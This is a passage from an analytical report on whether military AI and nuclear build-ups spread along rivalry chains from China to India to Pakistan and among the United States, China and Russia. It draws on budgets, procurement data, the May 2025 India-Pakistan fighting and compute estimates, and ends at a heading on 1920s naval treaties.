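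Taiwan and South Korea did start weapons programmes, and the United States pressed them to stop. Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, argued in 2014 that predictions of nuclear dominoes had been partly self-defeating. China's test increased interest in the bomb elsewhere, but it also frightened Washington into a stronger effort against proliferation. On this reading, the countries tended to respond to one another, but an outside power with leverage over them interrupted the process.

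Washington had less success with Pakistan, partly because of its own rivalry with the Soviet Union. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's nuclear work, but restored it in 1981 because it needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Pakistan's programme continued through the following decade. Whether one state's build-up led to another's depended on how threatened the second state felt and on what an outside power wanted at the time.

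### Other reasons for states to arm together

*Common shocks* are the most serious alternative to a chain of build-ups, because they produce almost the same pattern in the data. A regional war, a terrorist campaign or the end of the Cold War can move several countries' military budgets in the same direction even if no government is responding to another. After allowing for other influences, Collier and Hoeffler found that military spending was lower in 1995–99 by about 0.7% of national income, and they attribute the difference to the end of the Cold War.

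Yesilyurt and Elhorst compared a model in which countries respond to their neighbours' spending with one in which neighbours only share unmeasured conditions. With one source of spending data, the first model was much more probable (97% against 3%). With another, the probabilities were closer (53% against 37%). This is reasonable evidence that countries respond to each other, but not enough to attribute every shared increase to rivalry.

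Economic growth lets a government buy more weapons without making defence a higher priority. Dalton and Tandler note that India's military spending had roughly quadrupled since 1998 as its economy grew, but its share of national income had not risen in the previous decade. *Military Expenditures and Economic Growth* considers ambition, fear and legitimacy as reasons for great powers to spend more as they become richer, and only fear clearly requires a rival. Growth may explain much of India's build-up better than rivalry with China does. But Pakistan's response can still be a reaction to that build-up, because extra Indian weapons can threaten Pakistan even if growth paid for them.

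Domestic politics also has a large effect on military spending. Collier and Hoeffler estimate that a dictatorship spends more on its forces than a full democracy in otherwise similar circumstances, by about 2% of national income. They mention that Nigeria's navy, under long military rule, came to have more admirals than ships. Spending of that kind adds little that a rival needs to match, so even an accurate budget figure can make a country look more threatening than it is.

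*Imitation* is harder to separate from rivalry, as Collier and Hoeffler acknowledge. A government that is unsure how much defence it needs may take its neighbours' spending as a guide. States also copy one another's weapons for status or out of technical pride. In a paper for the project that Einhorn and Sidhu led, the Chinese scholar Tong Zhao wrote that China had followed other nuclear powers in developing new technologies, sometimes to master them rather than deploy them. According to Zhao, Chinese leaders believe the country's past humiliations show the danger of falling behind. A state with that motive might continue its research even if its main rival agreed to stop.

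Arms suppliers can make two countries' programmes look more closely linked, or less, than they are. The BrahMos cruise missile accounted for 28 of India's 60 missile tests. India developed it with a Russian company and intended to export it, and Dalton and Tandler think marketing was the main reason for so many tests. In the 2000s, American aid raised Pakistan's military spending while economic growth raised India's, and anyone comparing the two budgets could have mistaken the parallel increases for an arms race.

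The effect of outside money in general is less certain. In 2002 Collier and Hoeffler found no sign that development aid raised military spending. In 2007, in *Unintended Consequences*, they concluded that aid was an important cause of military spending and was fuelling regional arms races. Both studies used data for the same four decades, so their estimate of how strongly neighbours respond to each other may also depend heavily on the choice of model.

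## Is military AI spreading along the chain from China to India to Pakistan?

Military AI is too new for economists to have compiled the kind of statistics they have on defence budgets, and governments seldom publish what they spend on it. The evidence is mainly official statements, procurement notices, the work of regional specialists, and accounts of four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. It shows fairly clearly that Pakistan develops military AI with India in mind, but much less clearly that India does so because of China.

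### Whom each country's military AI is for

According to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), China's People's Liberation Army measures its concepts and capabilities against the "strong enemy", meaning the United States. Chinese planners expect the next revolution in warfare to come from "intelligentization", the use of AI, big data and advanced computing throughout the armed forces. One of their goals for 2027 is to make faster progress towards it. In 2024 China was investing in AI for drones, intelligence analysis, decision support, cyber operations and influence campaigns, but was still working out the doctrine for using these technologies.

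India matters less in these plans. In October 2024 India announced that it had agreed with China to disengage at the remaining standoff sites on their disputed border, and the US Department of Defense thinks China wants to use the calm to keep India from moving closer to Washington. The PLA also aims to be able to deter "other regional countries" by 2027, probably so that none of them takes advantage of a war over Taiwan. India could be one of those countries, but China would be deterring it as a bystander rather than trying to match it as an opponent.

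Procurement notices support this picture. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many were for ways to detect American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of those studied had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so the requests are better evidence of what Chinese officers want than of what they have. Both sources are also American and address American policymakers, who are bound to care most about threats to the United States. But Lou's account of China's own strategists supports the same conclusion.

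India has two opponents in mind. Its defence ministry set up an AI task force in February 2018 and, on its advice, created a Defence AI Council and a Defence AI Project Agency a year later. The task force wanted 10 billion rupees a year for five years, according to Indian Defence Industries' *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects*. The ministry earmarked a tenth of that, which OpenGov Asia puts at $12.6 million a year. Other AI projects have their own budgets. Fiinews' *Defence Ministry works on AI-based solutions* (2019) reported that a minister told parliament in January 2019 about AI software for signals intelligence that would cost 739 million rupees (roughly $10 million).

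Indian analysts tend to compare this programme with China's. In *AI in Modern Warfare*, an article for the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, Joshi (2026) compares countries by their number of graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the computing for AI. The United States has millions in use and China hundreds of thousands, while India has about 38,000 and expects another 20,000 soon. Joshi considers it unrealistic for India to compete with China in every area of AI and thinks it should choose a few that could deter coercion.

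India may also have first used military AI against China. At a summit in early 2026, Lieutenant General Dinesh Singh Rana said that the army had used predictive AI tools to counter Chinese attempts to overwhelm Indian positions at Yangtse, on the disputed border, in December 2022. Until then, observers had assumed that the United States had warned India. Rana gave this account more than three years after the event, and it's hard to tell how much the tools contributed.

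More of the Indian army is still assigned to the border with Pakistan than to the border with China, even though India's security elite has for years accepted that China is the principal rival. *Tactical Successes and Strategic Challenges in Indian Defense Policy* (Tarapore, 2026) cites a count of about 20 divisions for Pakistan, 16 for China and two that can go to either border. Some of India's AI is also used on both borders, including 140 surveillance systems that combine cameras, sensors and drones.

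Pakistan measures itself only against India. Its air force opened a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2020, and its army set up a centre for emerging technologies within its cyber command in 2022. *AI Arms Race And Strategic Stability Between India And Pakistan* (Mirza and Mujahid, 2025), published by the Islamabad Policy Research Institute, describes Pakistan's investment as minimal, citing a national robotics centre announced in 2018 with 11 laboratories and an estimated cost of $1.67 million. The paper says India leads the race and is "forcing Pakistan to follow suit".

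Sahar Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, similarly argues that the Pakistani army is investing in AI for surveillance, cyber operations and drones primarily to counter India's growing technological advantage. (This is a different Khan from the CISS researcher who objected to the word "chain".) In February 2026, Pakistan's air force completed the Golden Eagle exercise, in which crewed aircraft worked with strike drones and with loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it.

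### One programme seen from two sides

Joshi considers India behind China in military AI, while Mirza and Mujahid consider it ahead of Pakistan. Both assessments are right, and we would expect both if the three countries form a chain of rivalries.

In February 2023 the Indian army acquired its first offensive drone swarm, which can reportedly hit targets at least 50 km inside enemy territory. Joshi lists armoured columns, artillery positions and infantry bunkers as its targets, while Mirza and Mujahid single out vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. That use is plausible, since launchers for the short-range Nasr missile would have to come fairly close to the fighting.

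Comparisons of spending need more care. Mirza and Mujahid mention India's 2024 announcement of $1.25 billion for AI while discussing its military modernisation, but that money was for a national programme, largely for civilian computing and start-ups. It is about a hundred times what the defence ministry earmarks for AI each year. Some of the civilian money may help the armed forces, which can use the same chips and engineers, but nobody outside the government can say how much.

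India and Pakistan also disagree about rules for military AI. In 2023 India, Russia, Belarus and Mali were the only states to vote against a UN resolution that raised concerns about autonomous weapons. Pakistan voted for it and has called for legally binding limits. India prefers non-binding norms that keep its technological options open. These positions may reflect principle, but they also suit each country's place in the chain. A binding limit would restrict India's options against China and give Pakistan some relief from a stronger rival. India's views have also changed with its capabilities. In 1988 an Indian minister told the Conference on Disarmament that nuclear command systems were in danger of "becoming increasingly automated".

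### What AI did in the fighting of May 2025

India launched Operation Sindoor on 7 May 2025, after a terrorist attack the month before, striking nine sites in Pakistan that it associated with terrorist groups. The two countries then attacked each other's military targets with aircraft, missiles and drones until a ceasefire on 10 May.

Nearly everything the public knows about India's use of AI in these four days comes from Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems at the time and spoke to reporters that October. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation* reports that the army combined 23 applications to build a picture of the battlefield. One model used 26 years of data and live reports to predict where a particular Pakistani gun or missile unit would be. Sahni put its accuracy at 94% and said that humans stayed "in the loop".

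Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) adds that a joint control centre used maps of the most threatened areas to decide where to send resources. An army application also forecast the weather deep inside Pakistan, which helped gunners aim at long range. Rediff reports that the forecasts reached 72 hours ahead, while ThePrint reports 48. The difference is minor, but it shows how limited the record is.

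The 94% figure is hard to interpret because it isn't clear whether a correct prediction had to be within ten metres or within a kilometre, or how often the model predicted a unit where there was none. Guns that had stayed in the same place for years would also be easy to predict. Without those details, the figure can't show how much better the model was than an experienced analyst with a map.

It is still quite believable that India used AI to sort intelligence, since the army has named the systems and the ministry had told parliament about a project of this kind six years earlier. Tarapore thinks India beat Pakistan in battle but achieved little strategically. Nobody has worked out how much of the battlefield success came from software rather than good missiles.

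Both sides used drones. According to DW, India flew Israeli-origin and Indian models, and Pakistan flew Turkish-origin Songar and YIHA-III drones. But a drone can follow a programmed route or a pilot's commands without onboard AI. PIB, the Indian government's press office, credits an integrated command system with identifying and intercepting Pakistani drones in real time. Air defences have automated parts of that job for decades, so this is weak evidence of anything new. Sareen's *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia* lists autonomous drones and predictive logistics among the Indian systems in use.

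There is less evidence about Pakistan. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post (2026), sympathetic to India, argues that India used AI for targeting while Pakistan used it for disinformation, but its examples of AI disinformation are weak. Old footage of the 2020 Beirut explosion and video game clips are misleading, but they aren't AI. The one clear deepfake showed Pakistan's own prime minister conceding defeat, which Pakistani propagandists had little apparent reason to make. Pakistan's silence about battlefield AI could mean that it had little or that it preferred not to disclose what it had.

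### What India and Pakistan did next

The war shows up clearly in the military budgets compiled by SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute.

| | Spending in 2025 | Growth, 2024–25 | Growth, 2016–25 | Share of national income, 2016 | Share of national income, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | $336 billion | 7.4% | 62% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| India | $92.1 billion | 8.9% | 39% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
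| Pakistan | $11.9 billion | 11% | 19% | 3.2% | 2.9% |

Over the decade, military spending grew less at each step from China to India to Pakistan, as it would if each state matched only part of its rival's growth (a pass-through below 1). But spending fell as a share of national income in India and Pakistan and stayed level in China, so economic growth could explain the pattern without any rivalry.

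In 2025 the order reversed. SIPRI says the fighting pushed up India's spending and that the revised budget for buying military aircraft systems was 50% above the original. Pakistan's spending rose largely because of aircraft and missiles it ordered from China after the fighting and payments on earlier contracts.

India has since moved to buy weapons suited to another drone war. In December 2025 it gave initial approval to proposals worth 790 billion rupees, nearly $9 billion. News On AIR's *Centre clears Rs 79,000 crore defence proposals* (2025) lists loitering munitions for the artillery, a system for detecting and stopping drones, radars and long-range rockets. Initial approval is not a contract, and these items account for only part of the total.

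The army's plans for AI are more modest. *Army plans rollout of AI by 2026-27* (Dutta, 2025) describes a roadmap that covers drone swarms, combat simulations and language models that summarise long reports. In October 2025 Sahni expected a language model built for the military to be in service in about six months. By April 2026 the defence ministry was also discussing an AI centre with start-ups, according to *India Eyes ₹300 Crore Defence AI Hub* (Kaur, 2026). The centre would cost 3 billion rupees, equal to three years of the old earmark.

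In 2025, India was reacting to Pakistan while its relations with China were improving. In Richardson's equations, build-ups grew much larger when the middle state, here India, also responded to the one behind it, here Pakistan. India has seldom expanded its nuclear arsenal in response to Pakistan. It seems to respond much more readily to Pakistani drones and aircraft, but a single year that included a war can't show how long that will last.

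### How AI could affect nuclear risk

Sahar Khan says that AI is not running nuclear launch systems in South Asia, and that neither India nor Pakistan has signalled support for letting machines decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The concern is that AI in conventional forces could change what leaders believe and how quickly they have to act in a crisis between the two nuclear powers.

One danger is that AI could combine satellite pictures, drone footage and past movements to track mobile missile launchers that once relied on hiding. Pakistan's leaders might then feel the same pressure to fire first that the Arihant submarine could create.

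AI could frighten Pakistan even if it fell well short of making a first strike safe for India. Sahni's 94% can serve as a rough illustration, although he did not claim it for nuclear launchers. If Pakistan had 50 hidden launchers and India had a 94% chance of finding each one, India would expect to miss three. If the misses were independent, India would have less than a 5% chance of finding all 50, so it would be taking a great risk if it tried to disarm Pakistan completely. But Pakistan's leaders would see that they might lose 47 launchers by waiting.

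The misses probably wouldn't be independent, either. A decoy might fool the software everywhere at once, or a single intercepted signal might reveal many launchers. Neither government could be confident of the odds, and in a crisis each might assume the worst.

Khan's second concern is that automated air defences and faster targeting might leave a commander only seconds to check a warning. People under pressure tend to trust a machine's output, so a misread radar track or a false signal could lead to retaliation before political leaders could step in. Khan accepts that automation can also prevent some human errors. Faster analysis might give leaders more time to think, if they chose to use it that way. The danger depends largely on whether armed forces require a second check before firing.

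Drones can make it hard to tell who attacked, because the launch site may be hidden or an armed group may be acting for a state. Drone incidents are now routine along the India-Pakistan border. One government might send a drone because it expects to be able to deny responsibility, and the other might blame the wrong party. A cyberattack on communications that conventional and nuclear forces share could also be misread as preparation for a nuclear strike, even if the attacker only wanted to disrupt conventional forces.

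These mechanisms are plausible but hypothetical. Khan points to May 2025 as an example of how fast a crisis can grow, but does not trace any step of it to an AI error. The proposed remedies require fairly little of either country and would not weaken India against China. India and Pakistan could state publicly that humans will keep control of nuclear launches, set up a hotline for drone incidents, require a pause to verify ambiguous warnings, and informally agree not to interfere with networks close to nuclear command.

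The rivalry between the United States and China could also affect the nuclear balance in South Asia. Probasco and colleagues found many PLA requests for ways to detect American vessels under the sea. The same methods could help China find Indian submarines, which provide part of India's second-strike capability. Tarapore notes that Chinese survey ships are already studying underwater conditions in the Indian Ocean, apparently to prepare for more Chinese submarines there. If India came to doubt that its submarines could hide, it might build more of them or put more warheads on land, and either would give Pakistan more to worry about. So far this is only a possibility, and a sensor network in the western Pacific would be little help in finding a submarine in the Bay of Bengal.

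### A chain, or three countries adopting the same technology?

At first glance, the dates suggest a chain from China to India to Pakistan. In 2015, China made a national strategy of military-civil fusion, its policy of using civilian technology for the armed forces. India set up its military AI task force in 2018 and its council in 2019, and Pakistan's air force opened its AI centre in 2020.

But the United States also wrote a military AI strategy in 2018, and so many governments were taking up AI in those years that the order in which China, India and Pakistan did so may be a coincidence. Mirza and Mujahid themselves trace the surge of interest in the 2010s to cloud computing, better machine learning, large datasets and commercial investment, which any government could notice without watching a rival. India also created its AI council before its 2020 border crisis with China, so the crisis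 can't have prompted that decision. It may have influenced what India did with AI later, as the story about Yangtse suggests.

Spending is stronger evidence. The $12.6 million earmark is about one seven-thousandth of India's current military budget. India has other AI projects, so this understates the total, but a government that felt it was in an urgent race with China would probably have given the task force more than a tenth of what it asked for. Joshi blames the procurement bureaucracy, rivalry between the services and a risk-averse culture, so India's response could be slow even if its fear of China is real.

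The software's contents are a better clue to its purpose. India's best-documented military AI system used decades of data about Pakistan. Engineers could adapt the method to Chinese forces, but they would need data about those forces, because a model of Pakistani gun positions wouldn't help. So the system belongs to India's old rivalry with Pakistan, and India would probably have built it even if China had never built any military AI.

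The organisation of missile forces fits the chain more closely, though it isn't AI. India has openly considered a joint rocket force, inspired by China's, since 2021. Pakistan announced its own in August 2025, after India had used conventional missiles extensively in May. India still hadn't unveiled its force by early 2026, so Pakistan moved first despite supposedly being at the end of the chain. Pakistan may have been responding to Indian missiles or copying China directly.

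The clearest proof that military AI is spreading along the chain would be Pakistan responding to something India acquired only because of China, as it did with India's Arihant submarine in the nuclear case. There is no good example of this in AI yet. The evidence fits better with all three countries adopting a general technology at about the same time, and India and Pakistan then beginning to adapt it to their conflict with each other. India does have China as a standard to aim for, and fear of falling further behind may well lead it to spend more in future.

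China also affects Pakistan's military directly, by supplying it with weapons. George, Djokic and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* that China supplied 80% of Pakistan's imports of major arms in 2021–25, up from 73% in the previous five years. Pakistan received 61% of China's arms exports. By May 2025 China had delivered 20 of its J-10C fighters to Pakistan, the only country to have received any. These figures cover aircraft, missiles and other large weapons, so they don't measure how much AI China supplies. Pakistan also flies Chinese CH-4 drones, and their manufacturer is well placed to provide the software for them.

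Indian officers think Chinese help went beyond equipment. Sahni spoke of "overt and covert support" during the fighting. India used to plan for a simultaneous attack by China and Pakistan, but Tarapore suggests that it now faces "one front, reinforced", with China helping Pakistani operations in real time. It is unknown whether that help included intelligence processed by Chinese AI.

This support could produce a build-up in the opposite direction from the usual chain. China would develop a capability to use against the United States and sell a version to Pakistan, and India would respond to the new threat on its western border. Tarapore expects the danger there to keep more of the Indian army facing Pakistan, which would suit China. India also has outside suppliers, notably Russia, France and Israel, and a defence AI dialogue with the United States. Even if India and Pakistan agreed to limit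 the military AI they develop themselves, each could still get much of it from abroad.

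## Do the United States, China and Russia form a chain in military AI?

Most of the evidence suggests that Washington and Beijing measure themselves against each other, while Russia arms against the United States, NATO and Ukraine and gets little American response in AI. The three would form a chain if the United States developed military AI mainly to deal with Russia, since China's armed forces develop theirs mainly to deal with the United States. Russia matters far more in nuclear weapons, where AI may also have an effect.

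### Whom each government has in mind

The Pentagon's current AI plan refers to adversaries but does not name China, Russia or any other opponent, at least outside a classified annex. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, told the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). He called military AI a race in which "speed wins".

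Hegseth ordered seven projects. One will develop AI agents to help commanders with tasks from planning a campaign to striking a target. Another is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Hegseth also wanted the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. That deadline depends on when American companies release their models, and the memorandum attributes the race to commercial innovation at home. Much of the American programme would therefore probably go ahead whatever China did. That part would belong in the constant in Richardson's equations, which represents the arming a state would do without a rival.

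The memorandum also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, so the memorandum puts speed ahead of safety, as competitors do in models of AI races.

The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy, published two weeks later, is clearer about the opponent. According to the Polish research centre OSW (2026), it puts the American homeland and the Western Hemisphere first and China second. Clapp and Engel's *The United States' 2026 National Defence Strategy* (2026) reports that the strategy treats Russia as a "manageable" threat, mostly to NATO's eastern members. CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* adds that the Pentagon does not expect a conventional war with Russia to much affect what forces it needs.

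The strategy is also gentler towards China than its predecessors. CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* notes that the Pentagon no longer calls China a strategic competitor. But in August 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, warned that China could overtake the United States in the technology race and endanger its military superiority, according to the Russian news agency РИА Новости in *Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне* (2026). The American research institute FPRI (2026) interprets Hegseth's plan as an attempt to compete with China at spreading AI through large organisations.

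Chinese commentators watch American plans just as closely. In August 2026 the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) listed military AI, space and undersea warfare as its three priorities for dominating the battlefield. Its overview mentions only "potential adversaries". The Chinese magazine Globe, in an article on the news site 凤凰网, *白宫不装了，一张“作战地图”曝光* (2026), called the strategy a "battle map" with AI at its core. One magazine is weak evidence of official thinking, but the article fits the PLA's focus on the United States as the "strong enemy". In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed between themselves that humans should take part in military AI decisions, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

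The war in Ukraine is a better guide to whom Russia is arming against than any AI plan. *Russia and China in the Great Strategic Triangle* (Luchina, 2025) starts from Russia's confrontation with NATO over Ukraine and describes American missiles in Europe as a threat. Russian companies do compare their AI with China's, but as customers and imitators, so the comparison doesn't show that Russia is arming against China.

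### How large the gaps are

The largest AI data centres give a rough idea of how far apart the three countries are. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Epoch AI's researchers identified the cooling units in satellite images and calculated how much heat they could remove, which shows how much power the computers could use. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an Nvidia H100, the usual unit for such comparisons, so the site is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

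The true figure could plausibly be between 36,000 and 141,000, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's total. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects growth to 141,000 in early 2028, which would still be about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

Cottier and Bye found only two other sites in China that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. China also lags in chip production. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

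But China has access to more computing power than it owns. The Russian technology site ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), cites an estimate that China will rent foreign computing power equal to 1 million H100s this year, or about twelve Horingers, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The PLA could hardly trust foreign servers with its secrets, but a Chinese company could train a model on those servers and the PLA could then run copies in China. So renting probably does more to improve China's military models than to increase the number of copies the PLA can run.

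The data on Russia are much poorer. In *Russian 400 AI PetaFLOPS Supercomputer for AI Comes Online*, Shilov described a machine rated at 400 "AI petaflops", or 400 million billion simplified calculations a second. Depending on how much the calculations are simplified, that is equivalent to 200 to 400 H100s, at most a two-hundredth of Horinger's computing power. The machine is several years old, and Russian companies may well have built bigger ones since.

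Russia once had much larger plans. Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* reported a proposal for up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s, which Russia would have to get despite American export controls. Together, all ten would be about as powerful as Epoch AI expects Horinger alone to be in 2028.

Russian models seem closer to the leaders than this suggests. In a report carried by The Kathmandu Post (2025), Sberbank executive Alexander Vedyakhin said the United States and China were six to nine months ahead, and that the gap in computing power would probably grow. Sberbank makes Russia's GigaChat models, so it has a reason to understate how far behind Russia is.

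Russian companies have also kept up partly by borrowing from Chinese models. According to IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race*, the newspaper Novaya Gazeta found in tests that two other Russian companies, T-Bank and MTS, had built models on China's Qwen. GigaChat's developers admitted that China's DeepSeek V3 had "inspired" their model, which still failed some fairly basic tasks. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, Russia could fall much further behind.

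Some Russians agree with this ranking. Kirill Chernovol, an economist quoted in the Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol* (2026), calls generative AI a duopoly of the United States and China and thinks Russia can claim to be a "secondary AI power", on a par with Singapore and Japan in its number of cloud computing clusters for AI.

### Russian AI in Ukraine

Training the largest AI models takes a data centre like Colossus, but Russia can use AI in Ukraine without one, because a drone can recognise a vehicle with one small computer on board. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself, using an Nvidia module on a Chinese-made board. Ukraine has an interest in publicising foreign parts in Russian weapons, but it can also examine the wreckage. It is much harder to know how often the drone chooses the right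 target.

Russia's main rival in AI for drones is Ukraine. Each army jams the other's radio links, which gives both a reason to buy drones that can finish an attack without a pilot. Ukraine therefore responds to Russian AI even if the United States mostly doesn't, and the computing gap between Russia and the United States has little effect on that response.

The war has also given Russia data that neither larger power has, from years of fighting a well-equipped army that uses huge numbers of drones. Much of the American data from two decades of operations, which Hegseth claimed "no other military can replicate," comes from wars against far weaker opponents, so Russia's may be more useful for preparing for a war between major powers. If Russia shared that data with China, the United States would have a stronger reason to respond to Russian military AI.

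### Why Russia counts for more in nuclear weapons

The table compares the three countries' nuclear stockpiles with the computing power of one large AI site in each. The warhead figures are SIPRI's 2024 estimates, taken from *Strategic stability in a new era* (2025), an article from the US Air Force Academy. The Russian computing figure is for the older machine that Shilov described.

| | Nuclear warheads | One large AI site, in H100 equivalents |
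|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,708 | about 1.1 million |
| China | about 500 | 81,000 |
| Russia | 4,380 | 200–400 |

American planners can't ignore Russia's 4,380 warheads, but they could ignore its data centres and lose little. In *Nuclear Strategic Parity in a Tripolar World*, Lowther and Cimbala argue that the United States should match the arsenals of Russia and China combined. They complain that American analysts too often treat the two as separate threats that the same arsenal could deter in turn. Under a policy of matching both, a Chinese build-up would lead the United States to add warheads, which would in turn affect Russia. There is no comparable American demand to match Chinese and Russian AI combined, and Russia's computing power would add little to China's.

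Luchina, a researcher at a Moscow institute, gives a Russian account of the nuclear triangle. It uses a classification by the political scientist Lowell Dittmer, who distinguished four kinds:

- **Ménage à trois:** all three states cooperate.
- **Romantic triangle:** one state is on good terms with two that are hostile to each other.
- **Stable marriage:** two states cooperate against the third.
- **Unit veto:** all three are enemies.

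Luchina calls Russia and China a stable marriage, with the United States as their common opponent. In this account, any gain in US strength pushes Russia and China closer together. China's build-up is already spurring an arms race with the United States, and Russia will probably join it.

Luchina assumes that the three states are roughly equivalent, at least in that each can hope to influence the other two. That is reasonable for nuclear weapons, but not for AI, where Russia has little ability to make either of the others change course. Luchina also discusses American fears of Russia less than Russian fears of America. Luchina presents American worries about facing two nuclear rivals as a reason for the US build-up, but says little about whether Russia's threats over Ukraine made those worries worse.

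### How tracking one country's missiles can alarm another

AI could also connect the three countries through their nuclear forces. The United States could build radar satellites that follow moving vehicles and train software to pick out Chinese missile launchers. The Air Force Academy article cites the Chinese scholars Li Bin and Wu Riqiang, who think an American effort to develop such a radar is one reason for China's nuclear build-up. They also mention missile defences and anti-submarine warfare.

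Satellites in low orbit pass over many countries, so those used to find China's truck-mounted missiles could also look for Russia's. Engineers would have to retrain the software to recognise Russian launchers, but the satellites would already be in place. A system for tracking Chinese submarines would be harder to use against Russia, because seabed sensors cover only the waters around them and the software would need recordings of Russian submarines.

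The US government keeps the performance of its tracking systems secret, but the area they must search can be calculated. If a launcher can travel at 40 km an hour, that area grows with the square of the time since the last sighting.

| Time since last sighting | Farthest it could have gone | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 km² |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 km² |
| 3 hours | 120 km | 45,000 km² |

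Roads and rough ground would reduce these areas, and a launcher might stop. But a missile from the continental United States takes about half an hour to reach China, so even a launcher in plain view when the missile was fired could be 20 km away when it arrived. The attacker would have to keep tracking the launcher and either correct the missile's aim in flight or use weapons based closer to the target.

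False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 100,000 other large trucks, and the software recognises 95% of the launchers but mistakes 1% of the trucks for launchers. It would flag 95 launchers and 1,000 ordinary trucks, so more than nine out of ten alarms would be false. Following vehicles from known missile bases would greatly reduce false alarms, because most trucks never go near a base. The defender could respond with decoys, tunnels or jamming, or by attacking the satellites.

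More satellites would shorten the gaps and better software would reduce the errors, so launchers will probably become easier to track. Trying to destroy all of them at once would still be very risky. China long relied on any attacker finding that risk too great, a policy that Chinese scholars call first-strike uncertainty. Luchina points out that the policy is weak because it also leaves the defender unsure of being able to retaliate. China might therefore respond to American tracking well before the tracking worked reliably.

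One possible response is to build more missiles and silos. The Air Force Academy article cites an estimate of about 350 new silos in China, and notes that some may stay empty so that an attacker doesn't know which ones to hit. Another is to launch on warning, which means firing missiles when radars or satellites detect an attack, before the enemy's warheads can destroy them. This leaves little time to check whether the warning is real, so a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

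Russia has helped China with this second option. Luchina writes that Russian assistance with an early-warning system may allow China to adopt a launch-on-warning posture. An American sensor programme aimed at China could thus lead China to speed up its launch procedures with Russian help. If American planners then asked for more warheads to target the new silos, those warheads would threaten Russia too.

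Russia would probably worry less than China about the tracking itself. Luchina thinks the Russian and American arsenals are too large for either side to weaken the other's retaliation much by striking first. By SIPRI's estimates, Russia also has about 640 warheads on submarines, more than China's entire stockpile in 2024.

American sensors may not be the main cause of China's nuclear build-up. Tong Zhao argues that Xi Jinping sees a larger arsenal as a symbol of national power, and other analysts think China wants it for coercion, especially over Taiwan. If Zhao is right, an American promise to limit tracking would do little to reduce the number of Chinese warheads. The promise might still make launch on warning less attractive, because a country whose missiles can survive an attack can wait before firing them.

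### Are China and Russia one opponent or two?

China and Russia cooperate closely without promising to defend each other. Luchina says both want to avoid depending too much on the other or taking on its problems. *The Three-Body Trap* (Lee 2026) calls them "increasingly aligned strategically yet distinct operationally". In 2009 the two countries agreed to notify each other of missile and rocket launches. This is a sensible precaution even between friends, but it is also consistent with each still thinking about the other's missiles. Luchina dismisses deterrence between them as hypothetical, but quotes a Russian expert's warning that Chinese missiles could reach the main cities and bases in European Russia.

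In AI, most of the help seems to go from China to Russia. Russian companies already use Chinese models, and CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* ("Russia seeks a replacement for Nvidia") compares Chinese chips for Russian buyers facing a severe shortage. China may have few chips to spare, because Huawei produces much less computing power than Nvidia. These links are also commercial, which makes them much weaker evidence of military cooperation than Russia's help with early warning.

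The United States and China compete with each other in military AI, and Russia is an outsider that watches the United States. The three don't form a chain, because China and Russia have the same main rival. In the AI race, Russia is closer to a customer of one competitor than to a third competitor. Its large models provoke little response, so they add little to the danger of the race between the other two, though Russian drones can set off a separate race with Ukraine and its European supporters.

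Russia doesn't have to respond to American AI with its own AI, however. Luchina reports that the Russian Foreign Ministry wants the next nuclear treaty to take account of non-nuclear strategic weapons too, and expects the United States to refuse because it wants such weapons to use against China. If American AI made those weapons better at finding their targets, Russia would have another reason to keep or add warheads, just as Indian AI might give Pakistan one.

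## What happened to arms agreements that left a rival out?

Since at least the 1920s, governments have signed arms agreements that left out some of the states they worried about. Some of these agreements survived despite large and hostile *outsiders*, states that matter to an agreement but are not bound by it. Others collapsed for reasons that had little to do with any outsider. Most set a *capability limit*, a cap on the quantity or power of what a state may build. A few set a *behavioural rule*, a commitment about how a technology is used.

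### The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

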